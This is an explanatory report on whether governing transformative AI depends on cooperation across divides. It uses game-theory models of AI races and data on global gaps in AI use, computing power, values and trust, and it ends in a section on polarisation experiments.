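# Cooperation across societal divides as a condition for governing transformative AI

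## What does it mean to say that AI governance needs cooperation across divides?

Artificial intelligence (AI) governance consists of the laws, agreements, standards and institutions that steer how people build, use and share AI. Many researchers, and some governments and company leaders, hold that it depends on cooperation between groups that are unequal or at odds, such as rich and poor countries, rival powers like the United States and China, or opposed political camps within one country. Their reasoning draws on older work in economics and international relations about why groups with a common interest often fail to act on it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that the heads of rival American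 firms soon backed the call, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter supporting an international effort to develop the necessary tools.

The claim that governance "needs" cooperation can mean several things, however, and evidence for one of them may leave another untouched.

### Terms

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Electric power is a fair comparison, since it changed factories, housework and the hours people slept. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) distinguishes transformative AI from artificial superintelligence, a system that would vastly exceed human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. If transformative AI spread gradually, as industrial machinery did, other states could probably keep rough military parity with the leader. Much of the game theory on AI concerns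 superintelligence and assumes a large prize for the winner, so its conclusions apply only partly to slower forms of transformative AI.

AI governance covers more than statutes. Cars, for example, are governed by driving licences, crash-test standards, insurers' conditions and speed limits together. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (Whittlestone and Clarke, 2022) describes the purpose of AI governance as reducing the risk of harm while allowing the benefits of innovation.

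A societal divide is a lasting difference between groups in living standards, beliefs or political allegiance that shapes whom they trust and what they want. One example is the divide between two districts whose residents have voted for different parties and followed different news for a generation.

Interconnection means the links through which one society's actions affect another, such as trade, networks, supply chains and shared AI systems. In *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, Weyl, Evans and White (2026) describe how the US government ordered Anthropic in mid-2026 to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and how the company disabled the models for every customer within hours. People in other countries lost access because of a decision they had no vote in.

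Cooperation means giving something up or accepting a limit for a joint benefit, expecting others to do the same. Fishing crews cooperate when they all stay in port during the spawning season, even if they compete for the rest of the year. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, make the same distinction for AI companies, which could agree on a level of safety and still compete on everything else. They also point out that cooperation is not always good for outsiders, since customers gain when firms fail to cooperate and start a price war.

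### The prisoner's dilemma

Askell and colleagues define a collective action problem as a situation in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, yet each party believes that refusing is in its own interest. The best-known model of such a problem is the prisoner's dilemma, which comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions. Suppose two developers each choose whether to hold back, taking time for safety tests, or to race. The numbers below are illustrative. Higher is better, and the first number in each pair is developer A's.

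| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore A's better choice either way, and B's too, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. A promise to hold back does not help, because each side gains by breaking it. Measures such as fines, legal liability or the prospect of later retaliation help by changing the payoffs.

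*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) traces the game to the mathematician Albert Tucker and its use in international relations to Robert Jervis. In 1978, Jervis applied it to states that arm for their own safety when no higher authority can enforce an agreement between them. The usual AI example is a race in capabilities between firms or states. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of strategic scenarios for testing AI, includes one in which a defence minister negotiates limits on autonomous weapons with a rival. The minister does best by accelerating while the rival keeps to the limits. Safety research can create the same problem. It is partly a public good, a benefit open to everyone whether or not they paid for it, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that each actor gains when others invest in safety but prefers to let them pay for it.

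*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal study, states that the world is in a prisoner's dilemma over AI. This assumes that both players prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a game in which two reckless players earned 2 points each in any single round, while two careful players earned only 1 each. Game theorists call this Deadlock, and its players have no common interest in restraint. The game became a dilemma only because recklessness also built up a risk of losing everything over the whole race. Two careful players could then expect 59 points each, while two reckless players could expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Mutual recklessness is therefore the worse outcome once the risk passes about 13 per cent. Anyone who thinks the risk is lower than that would still prefer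 mutual recklessness to mutual restraint, and so would not see the race as a prisoner's dilemma.

### The stag hunt

Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, though either can catch a hare alone. The stag is better for both, but a hunter whose partner leaves to catch a hare gets nothing. This table is the same as the previous one except that the 3s and 4s have swapped places.

| | B holds back | B races |
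|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now A does best by holding back if B holds back, and by racing if B races. Both outcomes are stable, and expectations decide between them. Askell and colleagues give the condition in general form. Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B's cooperation. Let *a* be A's payoff when both cooperate, *b* when A cooperates alone, *c* when A alone defects, and *d* when both defect. Cooperation is rational for A when

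*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

With the numbers in the table, this becomes 4*p* > *p* + 2, so A should hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure of B. For the prisoner's dilemma, it becomes 3*p* > 2*p* + 2, which no probability satisfies. More trust can therefore lead A to hold back in a stag hunt, but not in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each letter also represents something that policy might change, and from them Askell and colleagues derive five conditions that favour cooperation: more trust, larger shared gains, smaller losses for those who hold back when others don't, smaller rewards for exploiting someone else's restraint, and a worse outcome for everyone if nobody cooperates.

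Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. Even the winner would risk war between great powers, loss of control over the system and a dangerous concentration of power at home, so each state should prefer restraint if it expects the same from the other. They add that the greater the advantage of mutual restraint, the less confident each state needs to be that the other will hold back. If mutual restraint in the table were worth 10 instead of 4, A would need to be only 22 per cent sure that B would hold back, and inspections that were far from perfect could provide that assurance.

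Their own example shows how fear can undo this. A government that thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its system will still build it if it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival will otherwise build one first. The argument also assumes that governments are rational and well informed. Katzke and Futerman do not defend that assumption, which they borrow from the advocates of racing to criticise them on their own terms. *GT-HarmBench* proposes the adoption of safe practices as a less dramatic example of the stag hunt. A company may be willing to publish its test results provided its competitors publish theirs.

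### The weakest link

In a weakest-link problem, the least careful actor determines the outcome for everyone, as when households along a river each maintain a stretch of the same flood wall. Suppose each actor chooses a level of care from 1 to 3, loses that many points, and gains points equal to twice the lowest level anyone chooses. The table shows one actor's net score.

| Own level of care | Least careful other: 1 | Least careful other: 2 | Least careful other: 3 |
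|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **2** | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **3** | −1 | 1 | 3 |

Each actor here does best by matching the least careful of the others, so nobody gains from undercutting a careful group. But cooperation gets harder as the group grows. Suppose that only levels 1 and 3 are available, and that each of the others is independently 95 per cent likely to choose 3. Choosing 3 is the better option if the chance that all the others do so is above one half. That chance is 90 per cent with two others but 36 per cent with twenty, so in the larger group a sensible actor chooses 1 even though it trusts each of the others almost completely.

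The release of a model that could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen might fit this structure, because nineteen careful developers offer little protection if a twentieth publishes such a model for anyone to copy.

Fudenberg and Koh analyse a closely related game. Two firms choose how fast to advance while a safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of institutions, rises at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, and only a paced advance is stable when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, both are stable, much as in the stag hunt. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their internal capabilities for longer.

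In this model, the leader creates the danger, and a reckless laggard adds none until it takes the lead. Cooperation among a handful of firms in one or two countries could therefore contain the danger. A weakest-link danger, which any capable actor could cause, would require care from all of them, across every divide.

Which game states are playing may depend as much on their beliefs as on the technology. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that either pause or race towards superintelligence, and assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. They vary the leader's head start, the size of the winner's advantage, the uncertainty about the technology and how bad the states think losing control would be. Depending on these values, both states pause, both race, the two face a trust game, or the leader pauses while the laggard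 races. The prisoner's dilemma falls within the range where both race, and that range is widest when the states are nearly level. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. However, the finding that the game depends on how bad states think losing control would be does not rest on the authors' politics, and it matters for divided societies. Two groups that disagree about how bad the same catastrophe would be are in effect playing different games, and one may think the race is worth winning while the other sees it as a trap.

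### Three strengths of the thesis

The strongest form of the thesis is that transformative AI cannot be governed effectively without cooperation across divides. One clear counterexample would refute it, such as a small alliance whose rules kept the danger low without its rivals taking part. The economist Dennis Snower, writing for INET Oxford (2026), an economics institute at the University of Oxford, comes close to this form when he lists AI governance with climate change, pandemics and financial fragility as challenges that no nation, ideology or bloc can solve alone. He does not show that AI governance has the same structure as the others, and the games above suggest that parts of it may not.

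*Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) calls cooperation between cultures "essential for the success" of AI governance and gives four reasons. Cooperation would spread the benefits of AI across the world, let researchers pool expertise, relieve the competitive pressure to neglect safety, and help products that cross borders work under different regulations. Only the argument from competitive pressure bears directly on whether governance can work at all. The other three support the weaker claim that cooperation would make governance fairer, faster or more convenient. The paper also qualifies its position by denying that every part of the world needs the same rules, and it treats deciding where common rules matter as a problem in itself. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge research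 centre, added in its summary of the paper that talk of an AI race between superpowers could undermine the prospects for cooperation.

The argument from competition goes back to Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote it. They were concerned with a divide between companies, and argued that if being first brings at least a moderate advantage, each company has a reason to cut spending on safety and its rivals have a reason to follow. In their view, drug companies avoid a similar race to the bottom because regulation, liability and market pressure already make carelessness expensive. Within one country, then, a state can enforce precautions that competitors would not take voluntarily. But AI companies can generally relocate, so national rules might lead governments to compete to attract them, which would turn a problem between companies into one between countries.

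*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives a different reason for cooperation, which is that the divide itself is useful. Two groups with different beliefs and values may each be willing to expose the public to some risks for their own goals. If both help govern the same AI system, two groups would be advocating for public safety instead of one, and each could have the authority to shut the system down. This would limit the risks that only one group is willing to take, but not those that both accept. Others deny the strong thesis, including advocates of an American-led race, who consider attempts at international cooperation potentially naive, according to Katzke and Futerman.

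A weaker form of the thesis is that one side could govern AI for a while, but its rules will not last or reach everywhere without the other side's support. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives an example from within one country. A 2023 US order required companies that built powerful models to share safety details with the government, and the requirement disappeared after a change of administration. A rule can therefore end when the party that made it loses power, though we can't tell from one example whether a rule with support from both parties would have survived. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues observe that the problem of reach arises whenever developers build a system in one region and people use it in another.

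The remaining form concerns legitimacy. Rules made without cooperation across divides might work and even last, but people who had no part in making them would have no good reason to accept them. Whittlestone and Clarke note that nearly everyone endorses privacy, but many people would give up some of it for life-saving medical research. Cultures and groups differ on how much privacy to give up, and no neutral method settles the matter, so societies need ways of deciding that will be "viewed as legitimate by all". Few existing laws could meet that standard if it were taken literally. A workable version would have to specify how much acceptance is enough, and from whom.

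E. Glen Weyl, a researcher at Microsoft, and Audrey Tang, who led Taiwan's digital ministry, wrote the book *Plurality* (2024) with many collaborators. It argues more broadly for technology that helps people work together across social differences. Weyl and colleagues apply this idea to AI. They argue from history that large technological changes succeed when societies invest in new institutions to absorb them, and that building such institutions requires "bridging divided communities" without suppressing real disagreement. Their precedents support the need for institutions better than the need to bridge every divide. The Bretton Woods conference brought together 44 nations to rebuild the world's monetary order. But ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, began as part of the American response to a Soviet satellite, so universities, government and private firms cooperated inside one bloc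 to compete with another.

India's system of digital identity and payments, another of their precedents, shows that a system can be effective but lack legitimacy. It gave hundreds of millions of people their first access to financial services. But failures in its identity checks also cut some of the most vulnerable people off from food rations, pensions and welfare, with low-caste, tribal and migrant communities suffering most.

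## How far apart are societies in living standards, access to AI and beliefs?

Since about 1980, the gap between countries' average incomes has narrowed, while income gaps within countries have widened. According to the *World Inequality Report 2022* (Chancel, Piketty and colleagues), the richest tenth of countries had average incomes around 50 times those of the poorest half in 1980, and slightly less than 40 times in 2020. Within countries, the average income of the top tenth of people rose from 8.5 times that of the bottom half to 15 times over the same period.

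Much of the narrowing between countries is due to China and India, and much of sub-Saharan Africa gained little from it. The narrowing may also have stalled. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) reported in 2025 that the gap between the most and least developed countries on its Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy, had grown for four years in a row. The Corner's *World Bank sees AI as opportunity for developing countries to accelerate growth* reports that developing economies are having their weakest average growth in three decades.

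These measures have well-known weaknesses. Tax records, the best evidence on high incomes, are limited in many poor countries, and average income is a poor guide to whether a school has electricity. People need electricity, internet access and basic literacy to make much use of AI. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), in sub-Saharan Africa in 2024, 32 per cent of rural schools had no regular electricity, 68 per cent had no consistent internet access, and 89 per cent of ten-year-olds could not read and understand a simple text.

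### Who uses AI

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI (systems such as chatbots that produce text, images or code). It groups economies into a richer Global North and a poorer Global South. The figures up to March 2026 come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The second-quarter figures come from *Colombia se consolida como el país líder de Sudamérica*, a Colombian news report by Blu Radio on the next edition of Microsoft's report. The last column shows the North's share divided by the South's.

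| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes this as a widening divide, and the gap in percentage points has grown. The ratio between North and South has hardly changed, however, because use has grown by about a quarter in both since early 2025. In the latest three months, use grew at a slightly faster proportional rate in the South. When two groups grow at the same proportional rate, the gap in percentage points widens until the group with higher use begins to run out of new users. We therefore can't yet tell from these figures whether the South is being left behind or is following the same path some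 years later.

In June 2026, 18.8 per cent of working-age people worldwide used AI tools, according to Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026). The United Arab Emirates led with 73.3 per cent. An earlier edition of Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found rates below 10 per cent in some of the least developed countries of Africa and Asia. The United States, where companies build many of the leading models, ranked only 21st in early 2026, at 31.3 per cent.

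Income explains much of this variation. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind the figures, found a strong correlation between AI use and gross domestic product (GDP) across 147 economies. Part of the reason is that fewer people in poor countries are online. Internet access reaches 90.1 per cent of people in the North and 65.7 per cent in the South. Dividing AI use by internet access suggests that roughly 31 per cent of Northern internet users and 23 per cent of Southern ones use AI, which narrows the gap from 12 points to about 7. Language also matters. Microsoft found lower use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages offer little text for training AI, even after adjusting for GDP and internet access.

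Microsoft estimates AI use from anonymous records of activity on its own products, adjusted for the devices people own and for internet access. Il Sole 24 Ore's *A livello globale, il 17,8% degli adulti in età lavorativa* (2026) reports that only people who spend at least 90 minutes a month with AI count as users. Coverage is poor in Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). The Finnish technology site ETN reports in *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* that the measure omits some newer services, and that Microsoft plans to expand it, which should raise China's figure in particular. If Microsoft counts China in the South, part of the present gap between North and South may come from how it measures use.

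The divide looks far steeper in World Bank figures than in Microsoft's, partly because the World Bank separates out the very poorest countries. In April 2025, nearly 25 per cent of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, against 5.8 per cent in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7 per cent in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7 per cent in low-income countries. These figures cover only ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not offer in China. The Anthropic Economic Index of September 2025 found that a country with 1 per cent more GDP per person used the company's Claude models about 0.7 per cent more per person. Israel used Claude seven times as much as its working-age population would predict, and India about a quarter as much. Claude is also unavailable in China, and Anthropic's customers include unusually many programmers.

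Surveys suggest the opposite. Nairametrics' *Microsoft warns Africa risks becoming AI consumer, cites weak adoption* (2026) mentions a study by Google and the polling firm Ipsos that put AI adoption at 62 per cent worldwide and well above that in Nigeria. A survey could easily produce such a figure if it reaches mostly people who are already online and counts anyone who has tried a chatbot. The World Bank also finds that businesses in developing countries have caught up with American ones in the share that use AI at all, but its survey covers only formal firms with five or more workers. Most people in the poorest countries work outside such firms, and the gaps are wider for small firms and for more complex uses.

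People in the North and South also use AI differently. Blu Radio reports that in an analysis of conversations with Microsoft's Copilot assistant, homework questions were 32.3 per cent more common in the South than the world average, while shopping research was 16.9 per cent more common than average in the North.

### Computing power and investment

Countries differ much more in their capacity to build AI models than in their access to chatbots, because using a chatbot takes a phone and a connection, while building the model behind it takes data centres, specialised chips and a great deal of money. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, at the University of Oxford, surveyed the data centres where cloud companies rent out AI chips. The New York Times reported from the Oxford data in June 2025 that only 32 countries had such centres, and that American and Chinese companies ran more than 90 per cent of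 those that other organisations use for AI work.

A count of sites doesn't show how powerful each one is. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) measured computing performance instead and found about 75 per cent of it in the United States and 15 per cent in China. But its dataset covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, and secretive owners, including Chinese ones, are the most likely to be missing.

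Private investment in American AI companies came to $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, a yearly collection of AI statistics. The previous year's edition reported $109.1 billion for the United States in 2024 and $9.3 billion for China. That comparison overstates the American lead because private figures exclude the large sums the Chinese government channels into AI through state funds. The figures also exclude what the largest companies spend on their own data centres. The World Bank projects that five American companies will spend $775 billion on infrastructure in 2026, more than Argentina's GDP of $681 billion.

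A country without data centres can still benefit from AI. The World Bank argues that because the industry is concentrated, poorer countries can adapt existing models to local languages and needs instead of paying to build their own. But they then depend on technology they don't control, and the Bank reports that the share of notable new models released openly has fallen steadily since 2020. By mid-2026, more than 80 countries had published a national AI strategy, including only one of the 25 low-income countries, Rwanda.

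### Forecasts of who gains

Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expect AI to widen the income gap between countries. *The Global Impact of AI: Mind the Gap* (Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) models the world economy based on how much of each country's output comes from work that AI can affect, how well its infrastructure, skills and laws prepare it for AI, and whether it can get the necessary data and technology. The paper estimates that AI could boost growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. In the model, better preparation and access in poorer countries shrink the difference but do not eliminate it, because AI improves a smaller share of the work done there.

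The World Bank's press release *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) puts 4.5 per cent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, against 14.2 per cent in high-income countries. The Corner gives the Bank's figures for jobs that AI could make much more productive, which are 16.2 and 18.7 per cent respectively. Poorer countries therefore have more than three jobs that could improve for every one at risk, while rich countries have about 1.3. These are estimates of what AI could do to today's jobs, and a job improves only if the worker has electricity, an internet connection and a tool in the right language. If exposure and adoption stay at present levels, the Bank expects much smaller productivity gains in developing economies than in rich ones. Its headline claim that AI could achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century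 depends on governments closing those gaps quickly.

UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* (2025), a report on Asia and the Pacific, warns that AI could reverse the recent narrowing of gaps between countries, because they start with such different levels of infrastructure, skills and state capacity. It also estimates that AI could add about two percentage points to the region's annual growth, but gaps could still widen if the best-prepared countries grow fastest.

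All these forecasts treat AI as a tool that spreads through existing jobs. An older IMF paper by Alonso, Berg and colleagues, *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (2020), comes closer to transformative AI. It models AI as a kind of capital, called robots, that can replace workers almost everywhere. Rich and poor countries differ in the model only in their overall productivity. Wages are higher in the rich country, so firms there have more reason to install robots, and they gain more when robots improve. Investment then moves from the poor country to the rich one, where it now earns more, and the poor country's output falls for a time. If robots replace only unskilled workers, the loss can be permanent, because the poor country's exports become cheaper relative to its imports. The World Bank already reports pressure on countries that sell call-centre and back-office work. However,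 nobody has tested the full model against events, and its result depends on robots being close substitutes for people. Where AI supplies expertise that a country lacks, such as reading chest scans in a district with no radiologist, the poorer country could gain more.

### Values

Countries' values moved further apart while their incomes moved closer together. In *Worldwide Divergence of Values* (2024), Jackson and Medvedev used the World Values Survey, which has put similar questions to national samples since 1981. They calculated each country's average answer to each question, using responses from more than 400,000 people in 76 countries up to 2022, and measured how widely those averages were spread in each round of the survey.

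Values diverged across the world overall, most of all on questions about tolerance and self-expression, such as whether homosexuality or divorce can ever be justified. The main split opened between high-income Western countries and the rest of the world. Countries with similar incomes tended to hold similar values throughout the period, but being neighbours increasingly predicted agreement, as values converged within regions.

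Societies can diverge in this sense without becoming more hostile, and even while moving in the same direction. If acceptance of divorce rises from 40 to 80 per cent in one country and from 20 to 30 per cent in another, both have become more tolerant, but the gap between them has grown from 20 points to 50.

National averages also don't show disagreement within each country, and different countries took part in different rounds. The more serious limitation here is that the questions were not about AI. Two countries that disagree about divorce may still agree that a chatbot shouldn't help anyone make a pathogen. But rules about what AI may tell a teenager about sex or religion would be harder to agree on, because they involve the values that have diverged most.

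### Hope, worry and trust in regulators

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries in 2025 how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. In the median country, 34 per cent were more concerned than excited, 16 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 42 per cent felt both equally. Concern was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50 per cent, and lowest in South Korea, at 16 per cent, and India, at 19 per cent.

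People in poorer countries are more optimistic about AI on average, but there are large exceptions. The clearest evidence comes from a survey of 47 countries by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, published by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG in 2025, which found that 57 per cent of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, against 39 per cent in advanced ones. However, the survey was conducted online, and people who answer online surveys in poor countries are likely to be younger, more urban and better educated than the rest of the population, which probably exaggerates the difference.

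South Korea is rich and relaxed about AI, while 48 per cent of Brazilians told Pew that they were mainly concerned about it. Yet in late 2025, 67 per cent of Brazilians told Edelman, a communications firm, that they trusted AI, compared with 32 per cent of Americans. The two results are compatible, since a person can trust a translation app and still worry about what AI will do to her job or her children's schooling. A country's place in such a ranking therefore depends on the question asked.

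Several factors could explain why people in poorer countries tend to be more positive about AI. They may have less to fear, since the World Bank finds that the share of jobs at risk is three times as high in rich countries. They may also have more to gain, because their countries are short of doctors and teachers. Their populations are younger, and younger adults are more excited about AI in many of the countries that Pew surveyed. People who have seen technology and rising incomes arrive together may expect the same again. These factors vary together across a few dozen countries, so a single round of polling cannot separate their effects.

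Income alone cannot explain why South Korea and Italy are so far apart, and neither can exposure to AI. South Korea and Australia had similar rates of AI use in early 2026, at 37.1 and 39.5 per cent in Microsoft's figures, but the share of people who were mainly concerned about AI was three times as high in Australia.

The effect of familiarity with AI is harder to assess, because the pattern between countries seems to differ from the pattern within them. Pew found that about half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States had heard a lot about AI, compared with 14 per cent in India and 12 per cent in Kenya. People in the better-informed countries were generally more worried. Within countries, however, people with more education and those who used the internet more often tended to be more excited, so we can't conclude from the national figures that learning about AI makes a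 person worried. Surveys that followed the same people as AI entered their work would be better evidence, and would also show whether optimism in poorer countries lasts as AI use spreads.

Pew also asked whether people trusted their own country and other powers to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55 per cent trusted their own, but this ranged from 89 per cent in India to 22 per cent in Greece. Americans were almost evenly split, with 44 per cent trusting their country and 47 per cent not. Fewer people trusted the European Union (53 per cent), the United States (37 per cent) or China (27 per cent). The question did not cover which rules people wanted.

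### Where the gaps coincide

Poorer countries generally have less access to AI. They have fewer users, hardly any data centres and little investment, and those with the least electricity and schooling are the worst placed to catch up. Income and access are most weakly linked among rich countries. For example, the rate of AI use in the United Arab Emirates is more than twice that in the United States.

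Values also vary with income, and increasingly with region. The rich countries of East Asia have not moved as far towards permissive views as rich Western countries have, so a negotiation that divided the world into rich and poor blocs would misrepresent their values.

Of these differences, attitudes to AI correspond least closely to income. India and South Korea are at opposite ends of the table for income but are similarly unworried, while Brazilians are about as worried as Australians on a fraction of the income. On average, people with the least access are more hopeful, which could make them eager for agreements that bring them AI and less interested in agreements that slow it down. Worried publics in rich countries might want the reverse. But the surveys don't include a direct question about that choice, and governments do not always negotiate for what their citizens want.

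The United States and China have most of the world's computing capacity, and their companies run nearly all the data centres that others rent, but neither is the most trusted to regulate AI. In the median country Pew surveyed, only about a third of people trust the United States to do so, and about a quarter trust China. More people trust the European Union, which has far less computing capacity.

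## Does being interconnected make agreement easier or harder?

Countries that differ widely in income and belief still rely on the same chips, cloud services and AI models. These links could make agreement easier because they give each side a stake in the other's fortunes and a reason to expect future dealings, and they may widen people's sense of who counts as "us". They could also make agreement harder by exposing people to views they find hostile and by letting whoever controls a link cut it.

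### Shared stakes and repeated dealings

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each developer gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Now suppose trade and investment tie the two together so closely that each also gains 40 per cent of whatever the other gets.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4.2, 4.2 | 1.6, 4 |
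| **A races** | 4, 1.6 | 2.8, 2.8 |

The shared stake turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If each side gains a share *s* of the other's payoff, restraint is the best reply to restraint when 3 + 3*s* > 4, or when *s* is more than a third.

A still needs to trust B a good deal. With a share of 40 per cent, A should hold back only if it is at least 86 per cent sure that B will too, and with a share of 60 per cent, the threshold falls to just over 50 per cent. Rival powers rarely profit that much from each other's success, so trade alone probably won't change the game between them. It might between close allies, or between companies with the same investors.

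Repeated dealings help in another way. Suppose the two play the original game many times, and after each round there is a probability *w* that they will meet for another. Each holds back until the other races, and then races for good. Holding back earns 3 in every round, while racing earns 4 once and 2 in every later round. Holding back is the better plan when

3 / (1 − *w*) > 4 + 2*w* / (1 − *w*)

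which simplifies to *w* > 1/2. The two sides don't have to like each other, but they must expect to meet again and be able to see what the other did last time. Countries that trade every day easily meet the first condition. AI may weaken it, because a government that thinks a lead in AI would leave its rival unable to retaliate has less reason to care about the next round.

### A wider sense of "us"

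The best-known test of whether globalisation widens people's loyalties is *Globalization and human cooperation* (2009), by Nancy Buchan, Gianluca Grimalda and colleagues. They recruited adults from the general population in Argentina, Iran, Italy, Russia, South Africa and the United States. Each participant received ten tokens, worth 50 US cents apiece, to divide among three accounts.

A token in the personal account kept its value. The experimenters doubled every token in the local account and shared the proceeds among four people from the same area, so each person, including the giver, received 25 cents per token. They tripled every token in the world account and shared the proceeds among twelve people, eight of whom lived in other countries, so each received 12.5 cents per token. An individual earned the most by keeping every token, but the world account produced the largest total payout.

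Buchan and colleagues found that people in more globalised countries gave more to the world account relative to the local one. Individuals who took part more in global networks did the same.

Cognition and Culture's *The future of human cooperation*, a commentary on the experiment, called it "minuscule evidence" in its subtitle. Six countries are too few to compare reliably, and nobody had more than five dollars at stake. The direction of causation is also unclear, since people who already care about foreigners may be more likely to make friends or look for work abroad.

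In *Social identity mediates the positive effect of globalization on individual cooperation*, three of the same researchers, Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer (2018), later found that people with more global connections identified more strongly with the world as a whole, which helped to explain statistically why they cooperated more at the global level. Participants still felt less attached to the world than to their country or locality. *Global social identity predicts cooperation at local, national, and global levels* (Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer, 2023) found that people who identified with humanity supported local and national goals no less than global ones, so identifying with humanity doesn't seem to require giving up local or national loyalties.

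A much larger experiment found that people still favour their compatriots almost everywhere. Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, had 18,411 people play a prisoner's dilemma online. Each began with 10 units of money and could give any of them to a partner, who received twice that amount. Participants made twelve such decisions, each with a new partner who was a compatriot, someone from another country, or a stranger of unknown nationality.

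On average, people gave away about 41 per cent of their money. They gave more to compatriots in all 42 nations, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. The difference was small, at about 0.2 standard deviations overall, 0.38 in China and 0.23 in the United States. The money was hypothetical in most countries, but Romano and colleagues paid some participants in Brazil, India and Poland, who showed the same bias as the rest.

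If connections between countries reduced this bias, the most connected places should show the least of it. Singapore and Canada, which both depend heavily on trade, were above the average, at 0.26 and 0.40, although Hong Kong was close to zero. The experiment did not test globalisation directly, so these cases are only suggestive. Wealth, the rule of law and cultural distance also did not explain the differences between nations, which were small.

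The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Favouritism varied nearly ten times as much among people within a nation as between nations, so global connections could affect how individuals treat foreigners even if national averages barely differ.

Romano and colleagues also found that people favoured compatriots without being especially hostile to foreigners, though the game gave them no way to inflict a loss on anyone. Participants expected compatriots to be more generous, and those who expected this tended to favour them more. This is encouraging for agreements structured like a stag hunt, because evidence of what the other side is doing can correct a mistaken expectation.

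### Exposure to opposing views

Networks also bring people into contact with opinions they dislike. *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in late 2017 in which researchers offered American Twitter users $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organisations and other prominent people on the opposite political side. The researchers did not tell participants beforehand what the messages would contain, and measured their opinions on ten policy statements before and after the month.

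Republicans who received the offer moved 0.12 points in a conservative direction on a seven-point scale, compared with Republicans who did not. The estimate was 0.60 points for those who could answer every question about the messages, but only 53 people did. Democrats became very slightly more liberal, but that change could easily be due to chance.

Bail and colleagues warn against applying the result to all settings. They studied frequent Twitter users who identified with a party, and the messages came from elites, who are more polarised than ordinary voters. They also could not identify what caused the backlash. For example, Republicans might have reacted to seeing more politics of any kind.

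In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2021) invited American Facebook users to subscribe to up to four liberal or conservative outlets, such as MSNBC or Fox News, and about half accepted at least one. Two months later, offers of opposing outlets had slightly reduced hostility towards the other party, compared with offers of like-minded ones, but political opinions had not measurably changed. Levy puts the effect of accepting a subscription at about one degree on a 100-degree scale of warmth towards the parties. On the same scale, the gap between Americans' feelings about their own party and the other grew by between 4 and 11 degrees from 1996 to 2016.

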